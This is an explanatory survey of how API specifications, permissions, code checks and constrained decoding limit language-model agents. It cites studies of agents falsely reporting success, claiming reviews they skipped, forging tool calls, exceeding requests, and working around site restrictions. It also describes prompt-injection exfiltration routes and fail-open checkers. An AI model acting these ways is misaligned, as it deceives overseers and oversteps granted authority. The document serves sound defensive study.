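# API specifications, planners and behaviour trees as constraints on language-model agents

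## How a language-model agent acts, and where it invents things

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. An LLM agent is a larger program in which the model repeatedly chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out, for example by reading a file, changing a flight booking or moving a robot's arm. An agent can mislead its user, as a chatbot that only answers questions can, but it can also take a wrong action, such as paying the wrong person.

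Engineers limit such errors partly by adding structure to the software around the model. This works because the model only writes text describing an action, and other code runs or refuses that action. One such structure is the specification of an API (application programming interface), the set of operations that one program offers to others. The specification is a machine-readable statement of which operations exist, what arguments they take and, in richer forms, when a caller may use them. Another is an explicit plan, a set of steps kept outside the model, where a person can read them and a program can check them. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, can produce the plan. A behaviour tree, a branching structure that determines at each moment which step runs next, can execute it.

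### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user types "send my friend half of the bill". Marron (2026) uses nearly the same request as an example in *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling*. A script passes a message to a model, gets back a figure for half of the bill, and passes it to a payment operation.

The surrounding code, or harness, first assembles the model's input: the request, the operator's standing instructions and a list of available operations. Each entry in the list has a name, a plain-language description and a set of parameters with their types. The schema is the part that fixes the form of a call (names, types, required fields, allowed values). Marron's payment operation has the name `transfer` and three parameters: an amount in US dollars, the payer's account and the payee's account. Entries in other systems can contain more. In *μ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice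 agents that serve several people at once, the entry for the operation that confirms a guest's order also marks it as one that changes data, lists the errors it can return, and includes the rule that an identical repeated request changes nothing the second time.

From this input the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names one operation and fills in its arguments:

```
{"name": "transfer",
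 "arguments": {"amt": 42.00, "payer": "acct-1017", "payee": "acct-2203"}}
```

The call has not moved any money yet. The harness parses the text, looks up the function name, and then either runs the matching code or rejects the call. Whatever the code returns, such as a receipt or an error message, goes back into the model's input as text, and the next turn starts from there. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a call.

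*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's run as a sequence of units $u_t = (c_t, a_t, o_t)$, each consisting of a thought, an action and an observation. The model produces the thought and the action, but the observation has to come from outside it. Many agent failures amount to the model writing the observation itself.

A language-model agent can invent the result of an action that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examines 469 failed runs of proprietary models that made no tool calls. In 462 of them, the model had written a proposed action and a final answer in the same output. The harness gave priority to the final answer, so the episode ended before the action ran, and the answer contained the result the model had predicted. The failures were partly due to the harness. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models in the study, issued tool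 calls in 61% of its runs under that harness and in 93.5% under an interface with native support for them.

### An errand with an order of steps

The bill task depends mainly on one consequential call. Other tasks prescribe a sequence, such as "search the pantry, then the fridge, for bread; if found, pick it up". An agent that controls a household robot, real or simulated, has only a few operations. The agent in *ReAcTree* (2025) chooses from ten, including "go to", "open", "pick up" and an explicit "failure". Observations are short sentences. In a run from *As Expected?* (2026), the agent goes to the fridge, observes that it is closed, opens it, finds no bread, looks over the countertop and takes a loaf from there.

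In that run, the model first reasons that bread is likely to be in a fridge. The task was to heat some bread and throw it away, so it could search in any order. If the instruction had said to check the pantry first, the same sensible guess would have violated it, without any invalid calls or invented facts. A plain list of operations cannot prevent this, because "go to" and "open" are allowed at every point. A plan is needed to fix the order of the steps.

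### Three kinds of invention

Confabulation is fluent model output with no basis in fact. In agents, its simplest form is a call that uses an operation or parameter that does not exist. For example, when the only listed tool is `transfer`, the model may call `split_and_send` or add an undefined field called `override_limit`. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a model that has seen `delete_file` many times and invents `wipe_disk`. Iyer ran 1,200 trials on ten models, with prompts meant to provoke such errors. The models named an unlisted tool 37 times, and 34 of those cases occurred when they wrote calls as free text without being constrained by the schema. Even a model with 675 billion parameters produced `wipe_disk`.

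Training seems to give models strong default names for tools. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed the tool list and sampled ten answers per query from six models. On average, the most frequent tool name made up 61 to 78% of the samples. When they gave two small models an equivalent tool under another name, the share of queries on which the model chose a missing or wrong tool rose from about a fifth to about a half. Both models have fewer than ten billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

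Code can catch this kind of invention by checking the call against a schema and rejecting any name or field that the schema does not list. Constrained decoding can prevent such a call by blocking tokens that would break the schema as the model writes.

A well-formed value with no source is harder to catch. The `payee` field takes an account number, and `acct-2203` looks like one, but if it appears in neither the user's request nor any earlier result, the model made it up. Marron gives the example of an agent that invents a customer number instead of loading it from the database. In the bread errand, the same error would be a call to pick up "bread 1" before any observation has mentioned bread.

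Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, make a neighbouring idea exact for coding agents. Let $\phi(a)$ be the set of conditions that a proposed action $a$ takes for granted, such as "this file exists", and let $s$ be the state of the workspace just before the action runs. Then

$$H(a,s) = \{\, p \in \phi(a) : p \text{ is false in } s \,\}$$

collects the false assumptions, and the call counts as hallucinated when $H(a,s)$ is not empty. In 4,398 recorded runs they confirmed 9,595 such calls out of 120,801, or about 8%. Only 13% of the 9,595 broke a tool's schema. Most of the others named a file, module or function that was not there, in a call whose form was fine. At least one such call turned up in 43.9% of the runs, though the sample holds about four failed runs for each successful one, which pushes that figure up.

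The definition has a gap for payments. If an agent invents an account number that happens to belong to a stranger, "This account exists" is true, $H$ is empty, and the money goes to the stranger.

Not every wrong value is invented. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) includes several attempts at splitting a $119 electricity bill among a user and three roommates, in a simulated set of personal apps. The right request is $29.75 from each roommate. One attempt identified only one roommate and requested $59.50, the correct share for two people. Another treated siblings as roommates and so requested the right amount from the wrong people. A third found all three roommates but requested $31.25 from each, which is not a quarter of $119. All of these requests are well-formed, so to stop them, code has to run a plausibility check, which tests whether a well-formed call makes sense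 given limits, current state and earlier events.

The remaining form is a false report, in which the agent says that a step succeeded when it did not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and gives the example of an airline agent that announces a refund of $686 when the database has no record of one. In the two errands, the agent might say "I've sent your friend $42" after the bank returned an error, or "I have the bread" with an empty gripper. False reports can also occur when the agent has no tools to call. *Empty Commitments* (2026) covers assistants without tools, built on four open-weight models, which described an action that had never happened in 8.7% of their responses. With a memory tool available, the model said in 10.4% of responses that a preference "has been saved" when it had not called the operation that saves it.

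Agents can also make up a tool's reading. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had a tool return an unreadable account balance. A model that then answers "$4,182.30" is reporting a failed lookup as successful. Their main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, under a prompt typical of deployed systems. The model misreported 45.3% of the time when the tool's reply had the status "ok" and a blacked-out value, but never when the reply had an error status. The 45.3% includes both invented or relayed values and invented reasons for declining.

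The remedy for false reports is a postcondition, a statement of what must be true after a step for it to count as done. Code checks the postcondition against the bank's records or the gripper's sensor and ignores the model's report.

### Why "confabulation", and what falls outside it

Most papers on tool use call a model's inventions "hallucinations". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model perceives nothing. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, therefore prefer "confabulation", the term for what patients do when they fill gaps in memory with plausible stories, without intending to deceive. In their view, a model that repeats an error from its training data is misinformed rather than confabulating. By the same reasoning, an agent that uses a wrong transfer limit from the documentation has not confabulated.

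Confabulation differs from deception in lacking intent, but it can be hard to tell which one a false report is. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) avoid this question by counting a final report as an overclaim when evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it, whatever the cause. They suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, and note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Such claims would be learned behaviour, though perhaps not lies. They also cite a clearer case from the evaluation organisation METR, in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their logs, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs showed clear evidence of forged tool calls, which gap-filling does not explain. The difference matters because a check that trusts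 a log the agent can edit will catch honest mistakes but miss forgeries.

Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which someone plants a command in text that the agent will read, such as a line in the friend's message saying that half of the bill is $5,000. The agent copies this value rather than inventing it, so a check that only tests whether a value occurred in some earlier message will pass the resulting call. A payment limit may still stop it.

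### How often current models do it

In 2026, Smyth and colleagues measured false reports by agents. They gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five long review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. Each proprietary model ran in its maker's own command-line program, and the files always fitted in the model's context window. The researchers compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had read. They leniently counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

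Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% (36% of all runs) ended with an explicit false claim to have reviewed everything, 27.5% did not mention the gap and 19.6% admitted it. Models differed more in style than in candour. Grok-4.6, for example, made such claims in only 8 of its 100 runs, but did not mention the gap in another 54. Runs with a false claim missed 58% of the planted defects, against 32% for runs that touched every file.

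These rates come from tedious work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour. They refined the jobs mostly against Claude Opus and used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort the reports into categories. The rates were lower in customer service. Advani examined 9,876 simulated conversations by agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of the 1,730 conversations that failed, 616 ended with a confident statement that the job was done. These false successes made up 36% of failures and 6% of all conversations. They accounted for 45% of failures in airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently.

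Prompt wording also matters. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models and found that 22.8% of responses after a tool failure contained a false claim of success, with the errors concentrated in certain kinds of prompt. In the three models tested first, the rate was 85% when the prompt forced a choice between fixed answers and close to zero when it was neutral. Those prompts also described different tasks, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

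A second model reading the log often fails to find the step where a run went wrong. Liu and colleagues tested thirteen models on 693 runs, mostly from agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, located the responsible step in 41.1% of the faulty runs. Everyday logs should be easier, because the researchers kept only runs on which four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not all agree. But faulty tool use was by a wide margin the hardest category for the five proprietary models, which averaged 11.6% on it. The researchers suggest that the difficulty lies in verifying the state of the environment, which the harness, unlike a reader of the log, can query directly.

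## Limits on what an agent can do: requested, checked or built in

The model only writes requests, so whoever builds the harness can decide beforehand which requests will take effect. If the harness has no code for closing an account, neither a confabulated call nor a planted instruction can close one through it. An API specification therefore limits an agent before any individual call is checked. That limit is often looser than the list of permitted operations suggests, because the operations can do more in combination than they can separately.

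### Every effect the permitted calls can reach

Suppose the payment agent has three operations, `list_payees`, `add_payee` and `transfer`, and the harness refuses any transfer above $500 or to an account outside the payee list. The agent could still send the user's whole balance to a stranger by adding the stranger as a payee and repeating transfers of $500 or less. The rules limit each transfer, but not the total or who the agent can add as a payee.

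The bound that an API sets is therefore the set of effects that some sequence of permitted calls can bring about. Let $s_0$ be the state of the world at the start, $A$ the set of calls that the harness will run (each operation with every argument value it accepts), and $T(s,a)$ the state that results from running call $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$R_0 = \{s_0\}, \qquad R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \{\,T(s,a) : s \in R_k,\ a \in A\,\}, \qquad R = \bigcup_k R_k$$

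and $R$ is the bound. (A call with several possible outcomes contributes all of them.) "State" has to cover more than the rows of a database. If a call sends an email, the recipient's knowledge of its contents belongs to the new state too.

The definition of $R$ does not refer to the model, so $R$ is the same whether the model is careful, confused or following a stranger's instructions. It describes the worst case and does not predict what will happen. For example, $R$ includes paying $42 to the wrong friend. Removing `add_payee` or capping the day's total would shrink $R$, but a cap needs code that remembers earlier calls, as do rules about the order of calls.

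*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a concept similar to $R$, effective authority, as the set of operations on particular resources that an agent can cause at a given moment, either directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. $R$ also includes operations that the agent can make possible later through its own calls. For example, adding a payee changes what `transfer` will do next.

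### An argument with two premises

The case for relying on an API specification runs like this:

1. The agent can affect the world only through the interface.
2. The interface offers only the listed operations.
3. So any harm the agent does, it does with some combination of the listed operations.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Whether the premises hold depends on the particular installation, and both often fail.

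The first premise fails when the surrounding program treats ordinary text as an action. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, traced where 40 open-source agents sent 917 model outputs. Free text steered what the program did next in 139 cases, and in 66 cases the program ran generated text as code. When a model's reply names a file, the coding assistant Aider adds that file to the conversation, so the model can act just by mentioning it. Text can also cause harm when people act on it. If an airline's AI agent reports a refund that never happened and a clerk closes the case, the customer loses money even though the agent made no harmful call.

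An agent may be able to bypass an API's limits if it has another route to the same system. For example, a payment agent may also control a browser logged in to the user's bank, and the bank's website will accept a transfer that the API refuses. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic's model Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping in most of the cases in the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). A limit works better where all the routes meet. If the bank caps the account's daily payments, the cap applies to both the API and the website.

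The second premise fails most clearly when one of the listed operations is general-purpose. For example, an agent may have access to a shell, a program that runs typed commands, through a single operation, `run_command`, that takes one text argument. That operation lets the agent do anything its account on the machine is allowed to do. Rejecting the invented `wipe_disk` from Iyer's trials achieves little if the model can write the same command as the argument of `run_command`. An operation that accepts any text in SQL, the language for querying and changing databases, has the same problem, since it can read a single order or delete the whole table of orders.

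Developers can replace a broad operation with narrow ones, such as `get_order(order_id)`. They can also keep the broad operation and give the agent a database account with read-only access to two tables, or run it on an isolated machine without network access. In that case the database permissions or the machine's isolation limit the agent instead of the specification, so an auditor has to check those.

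Some operations can do more than their names suggest. Fetching a web page sends its address to the server that hosts the page, so a planted instruction can get an agent to leak private data by putting the data in the address. Willison (2025) discussed a fetch operation for Claude that refuses any address the model has composed itself, and judged this its most protective rule against common attacks of this kind. He noted that this leaves a gap, because the operation accepts addresses that appear in the user's messages, and many applications paste untrusted text into those messages.

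Credentials can also give an agent more access than the specification does. Parkinson and colleagues use the example of a coding assistant that reaches GitHub, a site for hosting code, through a tool server. If the user signs in with an older kind of access token, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and all of them work on any repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. An operator could hide the other tools from the model, but the server would still hold the same token. A bug in the server, or another tool that can read the token, would restore the original access.

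### Permitted calls, forbidden sum

Even where both premises hold, the conclusion may offer little protection, because harmless operations can add up to a harmful one. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. The user had authorised each kind of step. The danger came from combining private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside, which security writers call the "lethal trifecta", and inspecting calls one at a time cannot detect that combination.

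Parkinson and colleagues propose that the software issuing credentials keep track of the combination. It would attach a tag to a session when the agent takes in untrusted input, another when it gains access to sensitive data, and a third when it can change state or send data out. A rule forbids all three together. Permissions also carry a price, and the price rises as the session approaches the forbidden set. If $\phi$ is the fraction of forbidden tags already present, the multiplier is

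$$s = \frac{1}{1-\phi}$$

so one tag out of three gives 1.5, two give 3, and the software refuses the third outright. Tags stay on the session after the agent gives up the permission, since whatever the model has read remains in its context.

Applied literally, this rule would stop an agent from committing a repair in the same session in which it read a stranger's bug report and the private code behind it. The tags also cannot follow data that the agent gives to an unrelated party. The paper sets out a design and reports no experiment, so it is unknown how often the rule would block useful work.

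The combination can also arise across several agents. If one agent reads the payroll and writes to a shared folder, and another reads the folder and emails suppliers, together they could leak salaries, though neither could alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats this as a design-time problem. It analyses the permissions of all the agents in an organisation and marks the combinations that need an approval step or a run-time check.

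### Least privilege and its price

The standard advice, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 as the principle of least privilege, is that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Organisations rarely achieve this even for ordinary software. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows held more permissions than they needed. A program that runs fixed code may leave its excess permissions unused for years, but a planted instruction can make an agent use any permission it holds.

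In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into misusing its own legitimate authority. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies the idea to agents by treating every tool the model can see as authority it already holds. On this view, the harness should expose a high-risk tool only when the task requires it and an authorisation covers it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines least privilege at five levels, which the bill errand can illustrate:

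- **Tool inventory:** the model sees `transfer` but not `close_account`.
- **Invocation:** the harness runs `transfer` only at the point in the errand where a payment is due.
- **Argument:** the payee must be the friend and the amount half of the bill.
- **Data:** the bank's reply confirms the payment and leaves out the account history.
- **Delegation:** a sub-agent that only reads the receipt gets no right to pay.

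Restricting what an agent can do makes it less flexible. In the GitHub example, a token restricted to reading one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the task after that may involve another repository. Narrow database operations have the same drawback. An agent with only `get_order` and `refund_order` cannot say how many orders arrived late last month, which one line of SQL would answer. When no operation covers a request, the agent may also substitute a similar action or invent one.

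Many products handle the extra needs by asking the user each time. Parkinson and colleagues report that, according to one vendor, users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but people who approve nearly everything are unlikely to read each request closely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore calls for measuring a least-privilege mechanism by its false denials, delays and burden on users as well as by the attacks it prevents.

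Parkinson and colleagues suggest a budget as a middle way. The agent starts with few permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, within an outer limit set by the owner. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills over time, and stronger permissions use more of it. One possible scale weights reading at 1, writing at 3 and administering at 9. The model is shown how much each permission uses, and can choose a way to do the task that uses less of the budget or return permissions it no longer needs.

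Agents do not reliably limit their own use of powerful tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 agents on 544 scenarios, and according to Parkinson and colleagues, six of them chose a more powerful tool than the task needed in over 30% of cases. Under the budget scheme, separate software would enforce the limits whether or not the model took the prices into account.

Zhu and Cai (2026) critically review work up to August 2026 in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. They call APIs the most legible interface for an agent because a service can authenticate the caller, validate the request, record it and return structured data. They separate action coverage (how many things an agent can do) from assurance (how reliably authorisation, verification and recovery work), and find coverage better documented in the work they examined. In their view, a laboratory agent that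 can run only approved procedures behind safety interlocks may deserve more trust than an agent that seems less consequential but has unrestricted network access and credentials.

### Three strengths of constraint

A developer can ask the model to follow a rule, test for violations in code, or remove the means of breaking it. Weng and colleagues call these constraints prompt-only, code-checked and capability-bound, from weakest to strongest. The table applies each to the rule "pay only people in the user's contacts".

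| Strength | Form of the rule | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The standing instructions contain the sentence | The model errs, or planted text overrides the sentence |
| Code-checked | The harness looks up the payee and refuses strangers | The check has a bug, or some calls bypass it |
| Capability-bound | The agent's bank credential can pay only registered contacts | The agent has a second route, or the credential is broader than the developer thinks |

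The last entry in the table differs from Weng and colleagues' view that a capability-bound constraint does not fail at all. Their view is true by definition if the agent really lacks the means to act, but the hard part is establishing that it does. Whether a constraint counts as capability-bound also depends on which program is being described. When the bank refuses to pay a stranger, the agent lacks a capability, but the bank's own software is running an ordinary code check.

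Leaving a tool off the list is a common way to remove a capability, but it works only if the harness also rejects calls to unlisted tools. Otherwise, the list is in effect a prompt-only constraint. Weng and colleagues found 138 gaps, across 28 of the 40 systems they studied, in which a program ran an action without properly checking that it had been offered. Goose, a general-purpose agent, accepted the names of tools that it had not offered.

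Constraints written only in the prompt can work well. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news article, describes a study of about 7,500 runs by four coding products. When the prompt included a sentence asking for the user's consent, Claude Code never went beyond the request. Without that sentence, it went beyond the request in 17.1% of the comparison runs. A later edit to the prompt could remove the sentence by accident. In another study that Playtech covers, agents received 2,208 underspecified requests for system administration, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one of the scenario's boundaries. Warnings about the consequences did not significantly reduce the agents' tendency to go ahead when the target was unclear.

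Code can't express some requirements, such as "reason carefully", so they can only go in the prompt. But there is little reason to leave a rule only in the prompt if code can test it.

### What 40 open-source agents enforce

Weng and colleagues also asked how often developers use the stronger forms and whether their checks are the right ones. The 40 systems come from GitHub projects with more than 5,000 stars each. They include the coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, personal assistants, and agents for research and trading. In their code, the researchers found 496 LLM call sites, places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. For example, a program might ask the model to choose the next tool or to judge whether a topic is acceptable.

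Each site has a contract in three parts. Preconditions restrict when the program calls the model and with what input, prompt constraints shape the request, and postconditions restrict which replies the program accepts. Reading the code shows which constraints exist, but a missing check leaves no trace there, so the researchers needed a standard that did not come from the code. They used four LLM agents, each with a separate context:

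- The first read the code around a site and described what the site had to achieve, leaving out how the code did it.
- The second saw only this description and derived the constraints that the site needed. To include one, it had to give a concrete failure that would occur without it, and the constraint could not rule out any legitimate behaviour.
- The third saw only the code and listed the constraints that the code enforced.
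- The fourth compared the two lists.

Three of the researchers reviewed the results of every step, in full or by sample, and made 17,428 judgments in all.

The programs contained 5,017 constraints. Code checked about 70.5% of them, 7.6% were built into what the agent was able to do, and the remaining 22% appeared only in the prompt. Among constraints on the request itself, 67% appeared only in the prompt. Of all the prompt-only constraints, 268 concerned only form, which code can always test. In TradingAgents, for example, the prompt calls for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

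The programs did worse against the 2,699 constraints that the sites needed, failing to meet 63% of them. They covered 39% of all the constraints only for some values, conditions or paths, and had nothing corresponding to another 15%. The code allowed what the constraint forbade in 5% of cases and enforced the constraint too late or too weakly in 4%. Postconditions had the highest failure rate, 72%, although code checked 97% of the postconditions that developers had written.

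In 82% of call sites, code checked something both before and after the call, but only 26 of the 492 sites with judged constraints (5.3%) met their whole contract. The second figure is low partly because a site had to meet every constraint in its contract. A typical contract had four constraints, and if each held independently with a probability of 37%, only about 2% of contracts would hold in full. The median site met a third of its contract, which is probably the fairer summary.

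The checks mostly concerned the form of a reply. The programs had 557 constraints for extracting and tidying the model's text and 479 for handling errors and retrying, but only 114 that compared a value with a list or a range. The extraction and error-handling code keeps a program running when the model's output is messy, but it does not check whether the proposed action was available or whether the amount makes sense.

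Capability boundaries were the rarest protection, present for 25% of the constraints that needed one. Developers used a code check instead for 40% and a prompt instruction for 8%, leaving about 27% with no matching constraint. Sites whose output steers the program did only slightly better than other sites, with 61% of their constraints unmet compared with 66%.

The main weakness of these figures is that they rely on a reconstructed standard. All four agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers were also the reviewers, so other analysts might have required somewhat different constraints. The description given to the second agent came from an agent that had read the code, so the code's design could have influenced the standard. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this problem, and leaving them out changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point.

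Agreement between reviewers on the derived constraints was 0.95 on one chance-corrected measure and 0.60 on another, Cohen's kappa. These measures diverge when reviewers accept nearly everything, so the 0.95 is weak evidence that they consistently spotted the few bad items. The study covers only open-source agents, each at a single version, and commercial products may differ.

### When the check itself breaks

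A check that calls another program or a second model can time out or return something unreadable. When that happens, the harness refuses the pending action if the check fails closed and allows it if the check fails open.

Weng and colleagues traced 146 gaps in 30 of the 40 systems to fail-open handling. Gemini CLI has an optional policy enforcer that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model should answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code returns "allow". Five of the function's six exit paths allow the call. Two later guards fail closed when a check reports an error, but neither is triggered because the enforcer has already turned every error into an ordinary approval.

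STORM, a research agent, has a smaller version of the same fault. It asks a model to reply "Yes." or "No." on whether a topic is appropriate, but checks only whether the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval.

Failing open is sometimes reasonable. If a spelling check on a draft crashes, blocking the draft helps nobody. Failing closed is the better default for payments and deletions, because a wrongly refused call usually causes a delay, while a wrongly allowed one may be irreversible. Failing closed also requires a person or a fallback to handle the refused calls. If the agent stops whenever its checker is unavailable, its operators have a reason to switch the checker off.

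Most of the gaps in the study could do little harm. Weng and colleagues set aside 1,407 of the 1,697 gaps, for instance because another check stopped the bad value or because nothing used it. For 114 of the others, enforcing the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed a path to harm. These 114 gaps reduced to 60 separate mechanisms, of which 38 triggered at run time. A small code fix that enforced the missing constraint stopped all 38, and in 23 cases it left no variant open.

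Of the 22 mechanisms that did not trigger, 15 were stopped only by a refusal from the model or its provider's safety layer, and that protection could disappear when a developer changes models. The researchers tested with a single substitute model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so their counts show that these weaknesses can trigger, but not how often they would with the model each system normally uses.

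## Schemas and constrained decoding: ruling out calls that do not exist

Formal errors in a call are the easiest for code to catch, because checking for them requires only the call and the specification. A harness can reject a call to an operation that does not exist without knowing the user's account balance or intentions.

### What a schema can express

Tool calls usually take the form of JSON, a text format for structured data. JSON Schema is a standard vocabulary for describing what a piece of JSON must look like. A schema for the payment operation might be:

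```
{"name": "transfer",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "amt":   {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 500},
     "payer": {"type": "string", "enum": ["acct-1017", "acct-1018"]},
     "payee": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^acct-[0-9]{4}$"}},
   "required": ["amt", "payer", "payee"],
   "additionalProperties": false}}
```

This schema rules out the invented field `override_limit`, because `additionalProperties` is false. It also rules out a call that lacks a payee, gives the amount as "forty-two" or sets it to $5,000. The `enum` line lists the only two accounts that may pay, and the `pattern` line requires the payee to be "acct-" followed by four digits. JSON Schema can also express conditions between fields, such as requiring one field only when another has a certain value.

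OpenAPI is a format for describing a whole web service. An OpenAPI file lists the service's endpoints, each of which combines a web address with a method such as GET (read) or POST (submit). For each endpoint, it gives the parameters, their types, where in the request they belong, the form of the reply and the kind of login needed. The files used in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) are up to 76,000 lines long, and one describes 523 endpoints of GitHub's API.

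A schema describes one call at a time and has no access to the state of the world. The made-up account `acct-2203` passes because it fits the pattern above, and a wrong share of the bill passes because it is a number below 500. The harness could replace the pattern with a list of the user's contacts, which would rule out the made-up account but not a payment to the wrong friend.

Specifications also state some rules only in prose, even though a schema could express them. Maninger and colleagues give an example from Google Calendar's API, where the description of the parameter `maxResults` limits a page to 250 entries, but Google left the schema's field for a maximum empty. A model that reads the description can respect the limit, but a program that checks calls against the schema will accept a value of 1,000.

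### Showing, checking and enforcing

Putting a schema in the prompt does not force the model to follow it. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested four widely used models, including GPT-4o, on writing JSON to a given schema. Common failures were values of the wrong type, values outside the allowed list and strings that did not match a required pattern. The three open models also produced unparseable output more often than GPT-4o did.

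The harness can instead validate the finished call. It parses the text, compares it with the schema and, if they do not match, returns an error message such as "`amt`: expected a number, got text" in place of a result. This catches every violation of the schema, but each failed attempt uses a turn, and the model may make the same mistake again.

Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls, but it needs access to the model's probabilities at every step. People who use a proprietary model through its maker's service therefore depend on whatever enforcement the maker offers. Maninger and colleagues, for example, could not apply their own constraints to GPT-4o.

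Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, compared three ways of presenting the same tools: prose documentation, a JSON Schema, and a JSON Schema with error messages that name the faulty field. They generated the prose and the schema from one master description of each tool, so the versions contained the same rules. The agent had to diagnose faults in a simulated software system by searching logs, reading measurements and running tests, within a limit of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. The averages per run were:

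| | Prose | Schema | Schema and field-level errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Well-formed calls that could not run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Well-formed calls that did not serve the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the schema, the agent made 1.67 fewer malformed calls per run but 2.10 more senseless ones. Part of the increase may come from how calls are counted, since only a well-formed call can count as senseless. The comparison is clean, but the evidence is weak because Sigdel and Baral used only eight tasks and one model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, which never solved a task. The detailed error messages did not change these averages, but a stronger model might make better use of them.

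### How the mask works, step by step

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Constrained decoding adds a program called a constraint engine to each step:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The engine adds each candidate token to the text so far and tests whether the result still satisfies the constraint.
3. The engine sets the probability of every token that fails the test to zero. The list of ones and zeros that does this is the mask.
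4. The engine divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. The program picks the next token from the new probabilities, adds it to the text and returns to step 1.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, state this as a formula. Let $s_{<t}$ be the text before step $t$, and let $m(s)$ be 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other. Leaving out the prompt and earlier reasoning, which stay fixed, the new probability of token $s_t$ is

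$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\, m(s_t)}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s} P(s \mid s_{<t})\, m(s)$$

so $Z_t$ is the share of probability that the model had placed on permitted tokens. If $Z_t$ is zero, there is nothing to pick and generation has to stop. This happened to one small model, CodeT5+ 6B, in 31 of the 395 main tasks that Maninger and colleagues set.

Suppose an email assistant has two operations, `archive` and `delete`, each of which acts on a single message, and the user asks it to archive a whole folder. The model gives probability 0.5 to `archive_all`, which does not exist, 0.3 to `archive` and 0.2 to `delete`. If each name is one token, the mask removes `archive_all` and leaves $Z = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$. Dividing by $Z$ gives 0.6 for `archive` and 0.4 for `delete`, so the mask doubles the probability of a deletion.

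Real models often split a name into several tokens, which changes the result. Suppose `archive_all` is split into `archive` and `_all`. The model first gives 0.8 to `archive` (0.5 plus 0.3) and 0.2 to `delete`. Both are legal beginnings, so the engine blocks neither. After `archive`, the engine blocks `_all` and the name ends there. The final probabilities are 0.8 for `archive` and 0.2 for `delete`, because all the probability of the invented name has gone to the real name that starts the same way.

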